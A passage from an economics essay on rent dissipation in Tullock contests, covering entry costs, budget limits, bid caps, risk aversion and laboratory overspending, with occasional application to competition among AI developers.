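When the followers are half as productive as the leader, a hundred of them bring dissipation to 74.5%, and adding more never raises it above 75%. The leader keeps the other 25% as profit, much as a farmer with unusually fertile land still makes money at a price where other farmers break even. If the followers are only a tenth as productive as the leader, one follower already produces most of the dissipation that an unlimited number would.

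Adding a second leader can reduce dissipation. With m leaders and very many followers, the same calculation gives dissipation of 1 − m(1 − q)² as long as the followers remain active. When q is one half and the number of followers is unlimited, contestants dissipate the whole prize if there is no leader and 75% of it if there is one. A second leader drives out all the followers, and the two leaders dissipate only 50%. Dissipation then rises as more leaders join. A contest with thousands of potential contestants can therefore fall far short of full dissipation if only two or three of them are strong.

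The leader's protection disappears if the followers' first dollar has an unlimited return, as it does when r = ½. Suppose the leader has a unit cost of 1 and each follower has a unit cost of 2. In a raffle, the leader wins 52% of the time against ten followers and just over 50% against a hundred. With r = ½, those chances fall to 16% and 2%, and dissipation approaches 50% as followers keep joining, just as it would without a leader. Unlimited first returns are implausible, so the raffle is probably the better guide to whether many weak rivals can greatly reduce a strong leader's chance of winning.

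### Rising costs of effort

So far the cost per unit of effort has been constant. Lahkar and Sultana (2023), in *Rent Dissipation in Large Population Tullock Contests*, allow it to rise with effort. With unequal contestants and costs of this kind, there is usually no exact formula for the equilibrium, so they approximate the contest by one with so many contestants that no individual affects the total. Dissipation is then the elasticity of impact with respect to effort divided by the elasticity of cost with respect to effort. If a contestant's effort e has impact eʳ and its cost is proportional to e^γ, dissipation is r/γ.

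This fits Cornes and Hartley's result. If outlay is proportional to e^γ, then eʳ is proportional to outlay raised to the power r/γ, so r/γ is the elasticity of effective effort with respect to outlay. A contest with r = 1.2 therefore has diminishing returns to outlay if γ exceeds 1.2. With γ = 1.5, dissipation in a large contest would be 80%.

The approximation is poor for small contests. Suppose three contestants enter a raffle in which an effort of e costs them e², 2e² and 3e², respectively. The large-contest formula gives a dissipation of 50%, but they spend about 32% of the prize. With ten contestants of each type, they spend 48%. The formula is less accurate when the chance of winning is concentrated in a few contestants, because it leaves out that a contestant who already has a good chance gains less from extra effort.

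Lahkar (2024) finds a similar ratio for contests in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between efforts instead of their ratio. In that model both impact and cost grow exponentially with effort, which makes it equivalent to a Tullock contest.

### What it costs to get in

The results for large contests don't explain why some contests have only a few contestants. One reason is that competing may involve a cost that doesn't improve the chance of winning, such as the price of laboratory equipment or the income lost by turning down other work. Part of the cost of catching up with the leading AI developers is of this kind.

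Cornes and Hartley study a model in which identical potential contestants decide one after another whether to pay an entry cost, k. Each knows what the earlier ones decided. Those who pay then compete as usual, and the entry cost no longer affects their outlays because they cannot get it back. In a raffle each of n equals expects a profit of V/n² before the entry cost, so people keep entering up to the largest n for which

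V/n² ≥ k

If the entry cost k is 10% of the prize, three contestants enter. After subtracting effort but not the entry cost, each expects 11.1% of the prize, whereas each of four would expect only 6.25%, which is less than k. The three spend 66.7% of the prize on competing and 30% on entering, a total of 96.7%.

| Entry cost, as a share of the prize | Entrants | Spent on entering | Spent on competing | Total |
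|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 12% | 2 | 24% | 50% | 74% |
| 10% | 3 | 30% | 66.7% | 96.7% |
| 5% | 4 | 20% | 75% | 95% |
| 1% | 10 | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 31 | 3.1% | 96.8% | 99.9% |

Cutting the entry cost from 10% to 5% brings in a fourth contestant and raises spending on the contest itself by more than 8 percentage points. Total spending barely changes, because the contestants spend less on entry. An analyst who looked only at the contest itself would think that cheaper entry had made it considerably more wasteful.

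Total spending does not change smoothly, however. If the entry cost falls too little to attract another entrant, the existing entrants save money and the total falls. When the cost falls far enough to attract one more, the total jumps. With two entrants it ranges from about 72% to 100% of the prize, but with ten it is always above 98%. If entry costs more than a quarter of the prize, only one person enters, winning unopposed and spending only the entry cost. Very expensive entry can therefore prevent a lot of waste, but moderately expensive entry mostly shifts spending from effort to entry.

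An observer can also infer a minimum entry cost from the number of entrants. If four contestants enter a raffle, a fifth must have found it unprofitable to enter, so the entry cost is more than 4% of the prize. The four entrants have then spent more than 16% of the prize on entering, in addition to the 75% they spend competing. Cornes and Hartley give this example and conclude that total dissipation is at least 91%. With r = ½, four contestants spend only 37.5% of the prize on competing, but each of five contestants would expect a profit of 12% of the prize before the entry cost. The entry cost must therefore be more than 12% to keep the fifth out, which brings total dissipation to at least 85.5%.

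This is a serious difficulty for anyone who infers from low visible spending that little is being wasted, but it applies only if entry costs limit the number of contestants. If a law allows only four firms to apply for a licence, entering may cost them almost nothing, and the original figure of 75% still holds. Higgins, Shughart and Tollison (1985), in *Efficient rents 2 free entry and efficient rent seeking*, object that such a limit only moves the competition to an earlier stage, in which people try to influence how many applicants the law allows.

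As the entry cost approaches zero, total dissipation approaches 100% in all the symmetric contests that Cornes and Hartley consider. In the raffle, spending on entry falls to zero and spending on competing rises to the full value of the prize. With r = ½, contestants still spend half the prize on entry, however small the entry cost. For example, an entry cost of 1% of the prize attracts 50 contestants, who together spend 50% of the prize on entry and 49% on competing. The 50% limit for a large contest with r = ½ therefore understates total dissipation if contestants had to pay even a little to enter.

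Cornes and Hartley also show that when there are several types of contestant, only the type best suited to small outlays enters once the entry cost is low enough. This result again assumes that the best type is numerous. A single leader, by contrast, keeps most of the advantage described earlier. For example, if the leader is twice as productive as the followers and entry costs 1% of the prize, four followers enter. The five contestants spend 64% of the prize competing and 5% entering, and the leader keeps about 30% as profit.

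### When entrants cannot coordinate

If contestants decide simultaneously whether to enter, there are still equilibria with the same number of entrants, but nothing determines which contestants enter. Higgins and colleagues instead let each potential contestant enter at random, with a probability that makes entrants break even on average, so total spending on entry and competition equals the prize on average.

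*Contests with endogenous entry* (Fu, Jiao and Lu, 2014) studies a version in which entrants choose their outlays without knowing how many others have entered. Suppose four people could enter a raffle for $100 and entry costs $10. Each enters about 82% of the time and then spends about $20 on the raffle. All four enter 46% of the time, and they then spend about $122 in total, including the entry costs.

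Enlarging the pool of potential entrants can reduce spending on the contest. Spending averages 67% of the prize with four potential entrants, 66% with five, and about 61% with a very large number. The average number of entrants rises, but only to about 3.6, and sometimes nobody enters and the prize goes unclaimed. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues found a similar effect only in contests more decisive than a raffle, but an entry cost produces it even in a raffle. Fu and colleagues conclude that an organiser who wants to maximise effort should generally invite only some of the potential contestants, even when all are equally good.

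These calculations assume that people judge their prospects correctly before they pay to enter. *Overconfidence in Tullock contests* finds that greater overconfidence always increases the number of entrants, and that overconfident contestants can deter rational ones from entering. Higgins and colleagues expected that if the last person to enter is risk-averse, competition will stop before it has used up the whole prize.

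## Adjusting for limited budgets and aversion to risk

Contestants may spend less than the earlier formulas predict because they have limited budgets or because they dislike risk. A newcomer can add more to total spending than those formulas predict if everyone has a small budget, but usually adds less if everyone is risk averse.

### When everyone has the same budget

Suppose nobody in a raffle for $100 can spend more than $20. Two equal contestants would otherwise spend $25 each, so both spend their whole budget. Three would otherwise spend $22.22 each, so they also spend $20. Four would choose to spend only $18.75, so the limit doesn't affect them. In general, a budget of B constrains n equal contestants in a raffle if

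B < (n − 1) · V / n²

and total outlay is then n · B.

| Contestants | Total outlay, no limit | Total with $20 budgets | Total with $5 budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $50.00 | $40.00 | $10.00 |
| 3 | $66.67 | $60.00 | $15.00 |
| 4 | $75.00 | $75.00 | $20.00 |
| 10 | $90.00 | $90.00 | $50.00 |
| 19 | $94.74 | $94.74 | $94.74 |

With $20 budgets, the third contestant adds $20 to total effort instead of $16.67, and the fourth adds $15 instead of $8.33. Equal incumbents normally cut back when someone joins, but they keep spending their whole budgets if they would still like to spend at least that much after the newcomer arrives. With $5 budgets, each newcomer up to the eighteenth adds a full $5.

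Small budgets might explain part of the Tullock paradox. If four firms lobby for a favour worth $1 billion and none can raise more than $5 million, together they spend 2% of the prize. But a firm's next dollar would add $37.50 to its expected winnings, so the firms would stay this short of money only if lenders were very reluctant to lend. A limit on something that money cannot quickly buy, such as computing power for an AI developer, is easier to believe.

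Che and Gale (1997), in *Rent Dissipation When Rent Seekers Are Budget Constrained*, also point out that when bidders must borrow, their total expenditure may understate dissipation. For example, suppose two contestants have no money of their own and each borrowed dollar costs them $1.25. If each spends $20 on the raffle, observed spending is $40, but the contestants pay $50. The other $10 is as wasteful as the rest if it covers credit checks and legal work, but only a transfer if it is profit for the lender.

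A budget limit can even increase total spending, because it leaves contestants with more profit, which attracts entrants. Suppose it costs $12 to enter a raffle for $100, before buying any tickets. Only two contestants enter, since with three, each would expect a profit of only $11.11 before paying the entry cost. If nobody can spend more than $20 on tickets, each of three expects $13.33, so a third enters. Spending on tickets rises from $50 to $60, and total spending, including entry costs, rises from $74 to $96.

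In theory, a budget larger than the equilibrium outlay makes no difference to risk-neutral contestants. *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict* (Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam, 2019) explains this prediction but reports that such a budget did affect people in a laboratory. A larger budget can also matter in theory if the money has another productive use. The paper also describes Jack Hirshleifer's "paradox of power", in which poorer players may put more into a conflict than richer ones and win a larger share of the spoils.

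### When only the newcomer is short of money

Suppose two incumbents compete for $100 and a third contestant, who is just as productive, has only $5. The incumbents would spend $25 each if they competed alone. When the third contestant enters and spends the full $5, they spend $24.79 each, so total spending rises from $50 to $54.58.

| Newcomer's budget | Newcomer's chance | Each incumbent's outlay | Total outlay |
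|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0% | $25.00 | $50.00 |
| $5 | 9% | $24.79 | $54.58 |
| $10 | 17% | $24.27 | $58.54 |
| $15 | 24% | $23.54 | $62.08 |
| $22.22 or more | 33% | $22.22 | $66.67 |

The two incumbents hardly react because each is at the peak of its best-reply curve, where a small change in rivals' spending barely changes its best outlay. The newcomer's first dollar therefore adds about a dollar to total spending. With m equal incumbents, it adds about 1/(m − 1) dollars. With ten incumbents, that is only about 11 cents, because together they cut their spending by about 89 cents.

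The newcomer's $5 brings in $9.16 in expected winnings, so a poor newcomer can find it worthwhile to compete without being much of a threat. Each incumbent's expected profit falls from $25 to about $20.60.

If the newcomer is much more productive than the incumbents, a budget limit can raise total outlay. Without a limit, a newcomer with 2.5 times their productivity would spend $22.22, and total outlay would stay at $50. With a limit of $10, the newcomer discourages the incumbents less, so they spend $21.65 each instead of $13.89, and total outlay is $53.30. However, total effective effort falls from 83.3 to 68.3 units.

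### Budgets in more decisive contests

Without budget limits, a more decisive contest between two equals produces more spending, up to the full value of the prize. Che and Gale show that when budgets are limited, a less decisive contest, meaning one with a lower r, can lead to more dissipation. They suggest that r could either reflect the political culture or be chosen by a politician. In the second case, a politician who wants lobbyists to spend more may do better to make the outcome less certain.

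An example with unequal budgets shows how the reversal can happen. Two bidders value a prize at $100, but one of them has only $30. In an all-pay auction, the richer bidder can guarantee a profit of about $70 by bidding just over $30. In equilibrium, the poorer bidder bids nothing 70% of the time and expects no profit, while the richer one expects $70, so the two spend $30 in total on average. In a raffle, both want to spend $25, which they can afford, so they spend $50 in total.

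| Poorer bidder's budget | Total outlay in an all-pay auction | Total outlay in a raffle |
|---|---|---|
| $100 or more | $100 | $50 |
| $60 | $60 | $50 |
| $50 | $50 | $50 |
| $30 | $30 | $50 |
| $16 | $16 | $40 |

The richer bidder always has enough money to outbid the poorer one and to spend $25 in the raffle. As with unequal valuations, a gap between the bidders lowers spending more in the auction than in the raffle. Adding bidders with even smaller budgets would not raise spending in this auction, because they would lose money by bidding. This fits Che and Gale's conclusion that contestants may spend less in total than the prize is worth, even when others are free to enter.

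The reversal in this example requires unequal budgets. If both bidders had $30, each would bid all of it in the auction, and together they would spend $60, which is more than in the raffle.

Calculating expected profits first, as in this example, avoids solving for the bids. *Equilibrium existence and expected payoffs in all-pay auctions with constraints* (Pastine and Pastine, 2022) gives simple formulas for these profits in a broad class of all-pay auctions where contestants face upper limits.

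### Caps that an organiser imposes

Lawmakers sometimes limit what lobbyists may give. Fang credits Che and Gale (1998) with discovering that such a cap can increase total spending in an all-pay auction with two bidders. If the bidders value the prize at $250 and $100, they spend a combined $70 on average without a cap. If the law caps bids at $45, both bid $45 and have an even chance of winning, so they spend a combined $90. The cap prevents the stronger bidder from outbidding the weaker one, so the weaker one has more reason to bid.

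Fang shows that this effect does not occur in a lottery. With the same valuations, the bidders spend about $51 and $20. A $45 cap cuts the stronger bidder's outlay by $6, but the weaker one adds less than $2. But Fang's bidders differ only in how much they value the prize. When a dollar buys some contestants more effort than others, a cap can raise total outlay in a lottery, as it did in the example of the productive newcomer.

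Fu, Wu and Zhu (2023), in *Bid Caps in Noisy Contests*, extend the analysis to contests with many players where the highest bid doesn't always win. They compare rigid caps, which forbid bids above a limit, with flexible ones, which tax bids. An organiser who wants only to maximise the total bid does best with no cap. One who also wants tax revenue may gain from a flexible cap but never does best with a rigid one.

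The best cap also depends on the mix of strong and weak players. Fu and colleagues find that a flexible cap is best when one strong player faces several much weaker ones and the organiser values tax revenue enough. When there are two or more strong players and the others are very weak, it is best to have no cap, because the strong players already push each other to work hard. A tax high enough to make the weak players competitive again would discourage the strong ones too much.

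The finding that a cap can make contestants in all-pay auctions spend more is also a poor guide to large contests. *Bid Caps in Contests* (Olszewski and Siegel, 2016) studies contests with many different contestants and many prizes, and finds that caps always reduce total bids when the cost of bidding is linear. If each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, a rigid cap can raise total bids, but the published version, *Bid caps in large contests*, shows that rigid caps always reduce total costs.

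### Constant aversion to risk

A risk-averse contestant values a 50% chance of winning $100 at less than $50. Constant absolute risk aversion is the easiest case to calculate, because a contestant's attitude to a given gamble doesn't depend on how rich they are. Their utility from a wealth of W is −e^(−AW), where A measures how risk averse they are.

Someone who spends x and wins a prize of V with probability p then has an expected utility proportional to

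−e^(Ax) · (1 − pK), where K = 1 − e^(−AV)

Spending more raises p, which helps, but also raises e^(Ax), which hurts. In a raffle with total outlay X, an extra dollar raises p by (1 − p)/X, so at the best outlay

K · (1 − p) / (X · (1 − pK)) = A

Among n equals, p is 1/n, which gives

total outlay = (K/A) · (n − 1) / (n − K)

This follows from the share function that Cornes and Hartley (2000), in *Rentseeking by Players with Constant Absolute Risk Aversion*, derived for contestants with different attitudes to risk. Dissipation depends only on the number of contestants and on the product AV. If AV = 1, a contestant values an even chance of winning $100 at about $38. The table shows dissipation for several values of AV.

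| Contestants | Risk neutral | AV = 0.1 | AV = 1 | AV = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50.0% | 46.2% | 30.2% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 65.5% | 53.4% | 30.9% |
| 4 | 75% | 73.1% | 56.3% | 31.2% |
| 10 | 90% | 86.5% | 60.7% | 31.5% |
| Very many | 100% | 95.2% | 63.2% | 31.7% |

When AV = 1, risk aversion lowers dissipation by only 4 percentage points with two contestants, but by 37 with very many. Adding a third contestant raises dissipation by 7 points, compared with 17 without risk aversion. In a large contest, each contestant has a small chance of winning, and risk-averse contestants value a 1% chance of $100 at about 63 cents. They therefore compete only until each dollar of expected winnings costs about 63 cents.

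The effects of risk aversion and diminishing returns to outlay multiply. If r = ½ and AV = 1, dissipation in a very large contest is half of 63%, or about 32%. As before, the factor of one half depends on the unlimited return to the first dollar.

### Who stays out of a large contest

Large contests tend to drive out the most risk-averse contestants. In a raffle for a prize V, someone with constant absolute risk aversion A competes only if total outlay is below K/A, where K = 1 − e^(−AV). For a $100 prize and AV = 1, that limit is $63.21. Two risk-neutral contestants spend $50 in total, so the risk-averse person would join them, spending about $10 and winning 17% of the time. Three risk-neutral contestants spend $66.67 in total, so the risk-averse person would stay out, even if they were as productive as the others.

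If there are enough contestants of the least risk-averse type, nobody else competes. Dissipation then approaches the level for that type, not for the average person. Cornes and Hartley show that it can even approach 100% when every contestant is risk averse, provided newcomers can be arbitrarily close to risk neutral. Finding in a survey that most potential entrants dislike risk would therefore be little help in predicting spending in a large contest.

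As with differences in productivity, the result requires enough contestants of the right type. Cornes and Hartley give an example with two risk-neutral contestants and any number of very risk-averse ones. Only the two risk-neutral contestants compete, and together they spend half the prize. If the first dollar the others spend has an unlimited return, they compete too, but their caution still reduces total spending.

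### When risk-averse contestants spend more

Risk aversion does not always reduce spending, because effort can work as insurance. A dollar spent on the contest makes a loss less likely, but it also makes the contestant poorer if they lose, which is when they most need the money. The second effect is small for a favourite who will probably win.

Suppose a leader competes for $100 against a risk-neutral follower with four times the leader's unit cost. If the leader is also risk-neutral, each contestant spends $16 and the leader wins 80% of the time. If only the leader has AV = 1, the leader spends $17.80, raising their chance of winning to 84%, and the follower cuts back to about $13. If both have AV = 1, the leader spends about $13.60 and the follower only $6.30, for a total of about $20, compared with $32 when both are risk-neutral.

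Even equal contestants may spend more when they are risk averse. *Risk aversion in symmetric and asymmetric contests* (Cornes and Hartley, 2008) credits this observation to Millner and Pratt for two players, and to Konrad and Schlesinger for any number. Suppose two people value each dollar equally until they are $70 ahead, and each further dollar half as much. In a raffle for $100, each spends $30 instead of $25, because the winner's spending up to $30 only reduces the gains beyond $70, which they value less.

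To rule this out for equal contestants, economists assume prudence, which means that the value of an extra dollar falls more and more slowly as wealth rises. The people in the example are not prudent, because the value they place on an extra dollar stays constant and then drops suddenly. People with constant absolute risk aversion are prudent. Treich proved that equal contestants who are prudent and risk-averse always spend less than risk-neutral ones. Cornes and Hartley extended this to unequal contestants in a raffle, as long as nobody has more than a 50% chance of winning.

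The proof compares the value of winning with the cost of spending another dollar. That cost depends on what a dollar is worth after losing and after winning, weighted by the probability of each. The value of winning depends on the average worth of a dollar across the wealth levels between those two outcomes. Under prudence, that average is no higher than the midpoint between a dollar's worth after losing and its worth after winning. If a contestant has no more than an even chance, losing gets at least half the weight in the cost. A dollar is worth more after losing, so risk aversion makes spending less attractive. The argument does not hold for a favourite, because winning gets more than half the weight.

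Risk aversion can also give a raffle more than one equilibrium, which makes its outcome harder to predict. Cornes and Hartley give an example with ten identical contestants competing for a prize worth 1. In one equilibrium, all ten spend about 0.056. In others, any three spend 0.184 each and the other seven spend nothing. These contestants become more risk averse as they get richer, which is unusual. With constant absolute risk aversion there is only one equilibrium, and Cornes and Hartley conjecture that the same is true whenever absolute risk aversion doesn't rise with wealth.

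### How the size of the stakes matters

Without risk aversion, the size of the prize doesn't affect dissipation, but under constant absolute risk aversion, a larger prize raises AV and so lowers dissipation. If A is 0.01 per dollar, total outlay approaches $100 as the prize grows, whether there are two contestants or a thousand. Contestants for a $1 million prize would together spend only 0.01% of its value. This is implausible for large companies, so economists shouldn't apply a value of A estimated from small gambles to very large prizes.

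A more realistic calculation takes wealth into account. Cornes and Hartley show that dissipation among many risk-averse equals approaches

(u(V) − u(0)) / (V · u′(0))

as long as the first dollar has a finite return. Here u(V) is the utility of gaining V, and u′(0) is the value of the first dollar gained. The ratio compares what the prize is worth to the contestant with what it would be worth if every dollar were as valuable as the first. With logarithmic utility, a common assumption, it is 95% if the contestants' wealth is ten times the prize, 69% if it equals the prize, and 24% if it is a tenth of the prize.

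Risk aversion may therefore help explain the Tullock paradox when individuals compete for life-changing sums. It explains less when the contestants are companies whose shareholders hold many other investments, because no single prize matters much to those shareholders.

Wealth can also affect spending in the opposite direction. Baik and colleagues summarise work by Schroyen and Treich, who found that richer contestants feel the cost of spending less but also gain less from winning, so greater wealth can raise or lower spending. In a two-person raffle for $100 with logarithmic utility, the first effect is stronger. Each contestant spends about $18 if they have $50, $22 if they have $100, and almost $25 if they have $1,000.

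Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2020), in *Rent dissipation in share contests*, consider a prize that contestants divide in proportion to their efforts, such as a pool of public funds. There is no risk in this case, but each extra dollar of the prize is worth less to its recipient than the last. If v′ is the value of an extra dollar at the equilibrium share, and the cost of effort is constant, then

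rent dissipation = (n − 1)/n · v′(V/n)

A larger prize gives everyone a larger share, which lowers the marginal value v′ and therefore dissipation. For example, if the value of a share is proportional to the square root of its size, quadrupling the prize halves dissipation. Contestants who spent 50% of a $1 million fund would spend 25% of a $4 million fund and 5% of a $100 million fund.

The same formula implies that contestants spend more than the prize is worth when the prize is small enough, here below $250,000. Dickson and colleagues use this to reconcile the Tullock paradox with overspending in experiments, where the prizes are small. The explanation is less convincing for cash prizes, because it requires a dollar won to be worth more than a dollar spent, although both would buy the same things. It is more plausible for a fund that recipients can spend only on a particular purpose.

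Because money is then a poor measure of contestants' gains and losses, Dickson and colleagues propose measuring dissipation as the share of the greatest possible total utility that the contest destroys. This share can't exceed 100% in equilibrium. They also find that diminishing value can restore an equilibrium in fixed outlays when r is high. With a power of one half, such an equilibrium exists for any r below 2, however many people compete.

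### Contestants who do not bear their full losses

All these calculations assume that losers pay for their own effort. A company that borrows to compete may instead go bankrupt if it loses, leaving its lenders to bear the cost. Cornes and Hartley mention a model by Skaperdas and Gan in which a loser's payoff doesn't depend on what they spent. A risk-neutral contestant then maximises p · (V − x) instead of p · V − x. In a raffle between n equals, the best outlay is

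x = (n − 1) · V / (2n − 1)

The table also includes contestants who bear half their losses.

| Contestants | Dissipation if losers pay in full | If losers pay half | If losers pay nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 57% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 86% | 120% |
| 4 | 75% | 104% | 171% |
| 10 | 90% | 151% | 474% |

If three contestants compete for a $100 prize and pay nothing when they lose, each spends $40 and expects a profit of $20. Lenders lose the $80 spent by the two losers, so contestants and lenders together are $20 worse off than if there had been no prize. The earlier proof that average spending cannot exceed the prize does not apply, because the lenders did not choose how much to spend.

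When only the winner pays, adding a third contestant raises dissipation by 53 percentage points, compared with 17 in an ordinary raffle. The increase is larger because each contestant becomes less likely to win, and so less likely to have to pay their bid.

When only the winner pays, risk aversion raises spending, the opposite of its usual effect. Two risk-neutral contestants spend $33 each, but two with AV = 1 spend about $41 each. Extra spending leaves a loser no worse off and reduces only the winner's gain, so risk-averse contestants give up more of that gain for a better chance of winning.

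Lenders who can see how much a borrower spends would charge more for riskier loans. If the terms fully reflected each borrower's spending and chance of winning, a risk-neutral borrower would again bear the whole expected cost, and spending would return to the level in an ordinary raffle. This overspending therefore occurs only if lenders misjudge the risk, cannot observe what borrowers spend, or expect someone else, such as a government, to cover their losses.

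## Checking the predictions against experiments and real contests

In laboratory raffles, people usually spend more than the theory predicts, and the excess tends to grow with the number of contestants. Laboratories are well suited to testing the theory because researchers can set the prize, the number of contestants and the cost of effort, and can see what everyone spends, including the losers. Most field studies measure performance instead of spending.

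### How much people overspend

In a typical experiment, participants receive a budget each round, spend some of it on tickets for a prize and keep the rest. Edward Millner and Michael Pratt ran the first such test in 1989, with pairs competing repeatedly for $8. The equilibrium outlay is $2 each, but participants spent significantly more on average. Their outlays also varied widely, although everyone was in the same position.

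*Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 studies of raffles between equal contestants. Average spending was significantly above equilibrium in 28 of them, by between 10% and 256%, and the median excess was 72%. In a two-person raffle, an excess of 72% would raise dissipation from 50% to 86%. In several studies, participants lost money on average.

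This makes the Tullock paradox harder to explain, since people in laboratories spend too much while real rent seekers appear to spend too little. But people do not overspend in every kind of contest. Sheremeta notes that average effort is usually close to the prediction in rank-order tournaments, where the highest output wins and output is effort plus luck.

### Adding contestants

Lim, Matros and Turocy (2013), in *Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests*, compared groups of two, four and nine. About 50 people took part at each group size, and each person played at only one. They competed for $10 in each of ten rounds, with a budget of $12 and new rivals each round. The table shows the results as percentages of the prize.

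| Contestants | Equilibrium outlay of each | Actual outlay of each | Excess | Equilibrium total | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 33.1 | 32% | 50 | 66 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 30.0 | 60% | 75 | 120 |
| 9 | 9.9 | 32.6 | 230% | 89 | 293 |

The theory predicted that individuals would spend 60% less in groups of nine than in pairs, but individual spending did not differ significantly between the two. Total spending therefore rose almost in proportion to the number of contestants. Given what the others were spending, a member of a nine-person group would have done best to spend nothing, but the average member paid $3.26 for a one-in-nine chance of $10, an expected loss of about $2.15 a round.

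In *Group Size and Matching Protocol in Contests*, Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2021) compared contests of two and three people, sizes closer to a race between a few large organisations. They also varied whether people faced the same rivals in all 25 rounds or new ones each round. The prize was 180 tokens, so each person's equilibrium outlay was 45 tokens in pairs and 40 in groups of three.

| Rivals | Outlay of each, two contestants | Outlay of each, three contestants | Total, two contestants | Total, three contestants |
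|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same every round | 53.9 | 59.6 | 60% of prize | 99% of prize |
| New every round | 58.9 | 56.5 | 65% of prize | 94% of prize |

In theory, a third contestant adds 17 percentage points to dissipation. Here the totals were higher with three contestants than with two, by 39 points when rivals were fixed and 29 points when they changed, again because individual outlays hardly differed between group sizes.

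Pairs spent significantly less when they kept the same rival from round to round, but groups of three did not spend significantly less when they stayed together. Baik and colleagues suggest that two rivals can restrain each other because either can respond to high spending by spending heavily in the next round. With three contestants, that response also punishes the one who held back. If this explanation is right, a third organisation could both add its own spending and end the restraint between the first two.

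Explicit agreement can reduce spending much further. In an experiment Sheremeta describes, two contestants, or two competing groups, could talk to each other, and they usually agreed to spend almost nothing. Most laboratory contests forbid communication, so they may overstate spending among a few organisations that can negotiate and check whether the others keep their promises.

Other experiments did find that people spend less when they have more rivals. In *An Experimental Analysis of Rent Seeking under Varying Competitive Conditions*, Anderson and Stafford (2003) asked participants to decide what to spend in six different contests, then played out one of them for money. Individual spending generally fell as the number of rivals rose, although it was higher in groups of five than in groups of two or four. Total spending increased with the number of rivals, as predicted.

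Lim and colleagues suggest that seeing more than one group size may have prompted Anderson and Stafford's participants to respond to the number of rivals, since their own participants never had to think about a different group size. An established AI developer would notice a new competitor, so Anderson and Stafford's design may be the better guide in this respect. Total spending rose with the number of contestants in both experiments, but the evidence is mixed on whether incumbents spend less when rivals enter.

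### Unequal costs and the choice to enter

Anderson and Stafford also tested entry fees and unequal costs. Both reduced the number of people who took part, as predicted, but overall participation was much lower than predicted. The entry fee also reduced spending, but unequal costs did not generally do so, contrary to the usual discouragement effect. However, participants decided only once, so they had no chance to learn from losing to a stronger rival.

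In *Endogenous entry in contests* (Morgan, Orzen and Sefton, 2012), people chose between entering a contest and taking a fixed payment. In theory, people enter until both options are worth the same. Entry and spending rose with the prize, though not to the predicted levels. Entrants earned less than the fixed payment when the prize was small and more when it was large, so with the large prize, entry had not used up the available profit. Lim and colleagues report that individual outlays in this experiment were generally lower when more people had entered.

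These results suggest that the participation test can overpredict entry, because some people stay out of contests in which they could expect to profit. The results are weaker evidence about companies. A student loses very little by passing up a small gamble, while a company deciding whether to join an AI race can spend months studying its prospects.

### Mistakes and the size of the budget

One explanation for overspending is that people make mistakes. Someone who picked an outlay at random would spend half their budget on average. If people are partly confused, their average outlay should fall between the equilibrium and half the budget. In the experiment with groups of two, four and nine, half the budget was 60% of the prize. That is much further above the equilibrium for nine contestants than for two, so mistakes can explain why overspending grew with the size of the group.

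Sheremeta tested whether overspending comes from mistakes in an experiment with four contestants, a prize of 120 tokens and an equilibrium outlay of 22.5 tokens each. With a budget of 60, random choices would average 30 tokens, and participants spent 29.3 on average. With a budget of 40, random choices would average 20, and participants spent 21.0, slightly less than the equilibrium. This is good evidence for mistakes because few other explanations predict that overspending will disappear when the budget is small.

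Baik and colleagues found that a very large budget reduced spending. Participants competed in groups of three for 180 tokens, and the equilibrium outlay was 40 tokens each.

| Budget per round | Average outlay | Excess over equilibrium | Total, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 46.4 | 16% | 77% |
| 180 | 69.5 | 74% | 116% |
| 540 | 45.9 | 15% | 76% |

If mistakes were the only cause, spending should have been highest with a budget of 540 tokens. Baik and colleagues suggest that people with such a large budget felt richer and cared less about winning. To test this, they gave another group a budget of 180 tokens and a separate payment that participants could not spend on the contest. This group spent less than those who had only the 180 tokens, and about as much as those with 540.

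The same pattern appears across experiments. Chowdhury and Marini (2023) reanalysed the data from Sheremeta's review in a comment with the same main title, *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*. Their estimates imply that overspending peaks when the budget is about 1.4 times the prize, and that each additional contestant raises overspending by about 21 percentage points. These figures are rough because the data consist of only 39 averages from five Western countries, and Chowdhury and Marini could not give more weight to the more precise studies.

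Mistakes are easy to make in a raffle because they cost little. If three rivals each spend the equilibrium $18.75 on a $100 prize, a fourth contestant who spends twice that gives up only $3.75 in expected profit. That loss is hard to notice when each round ends in either a large win or nothing. In groups of nine, when people changed their spending between rounds, they moved towards the more profitable choice only 49% of the time, compared with 65% in pairs.

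*Information feedback and contest structure in rent-seeking games* finds that people in a raffle spend less when they receive feedback about their rivals as well as themselves. Experience also seems to reduce overspending. In Chowdhury and Marini's analysis, the excess is about 45 percentage points higher when people play only once than when they play repeatedly against changing rivals. Large organisations can hire analysts to avoid simple errors, but if the race for advanced AI happens only once, they cannot learn from earlier rounds.

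Sheremeta reports that people spend less on a contest when they have earned their budget than when the experimenter has given it to them. A company competing with investors' money could resemble either group.

### Joy of winning

People may also spend more because they enjoy winning. At the end of another of Sheremeta's experiments, participants competed for a prize of zero. More than 40% of them bid something, even though they still had to pay whatever they bid. These participants also tended to spend more than the others when the prize was real, although the correlation was modest (0.31). Some may have bid for the zero prize because they were confused or felt that the experimenter expected them to take part.

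A fixed pleasure from winning does not explain the results for groups of two, four and nine, where the excess over predicted spending rose from 32% to 230%. If winning is worth an extra w, contestants act as if the prize were V + w, so every outlay rises by the same percentage whatever the number of contestants. To match the results, the pleasure of winning a $10 prize would have to be worth about $3 in a group of two, $6 in a group of four and $23 in a group of nine. People may enjoy beating eight rivals more than beating one, but probably not by that much.

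Sheremeta cites an experiment in which 67% of participants behaved as if they cared how their earnings compared with others', and 51% as if they valued winning itself. These motives might be stronger in a race between countries, where the prize may include an advantage over a rival. If it does, an analyst should include that advantage in the value of the prize when calculating dissipation. Leaving it out would make sensible spending look like a mistake.

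### Overconfidence

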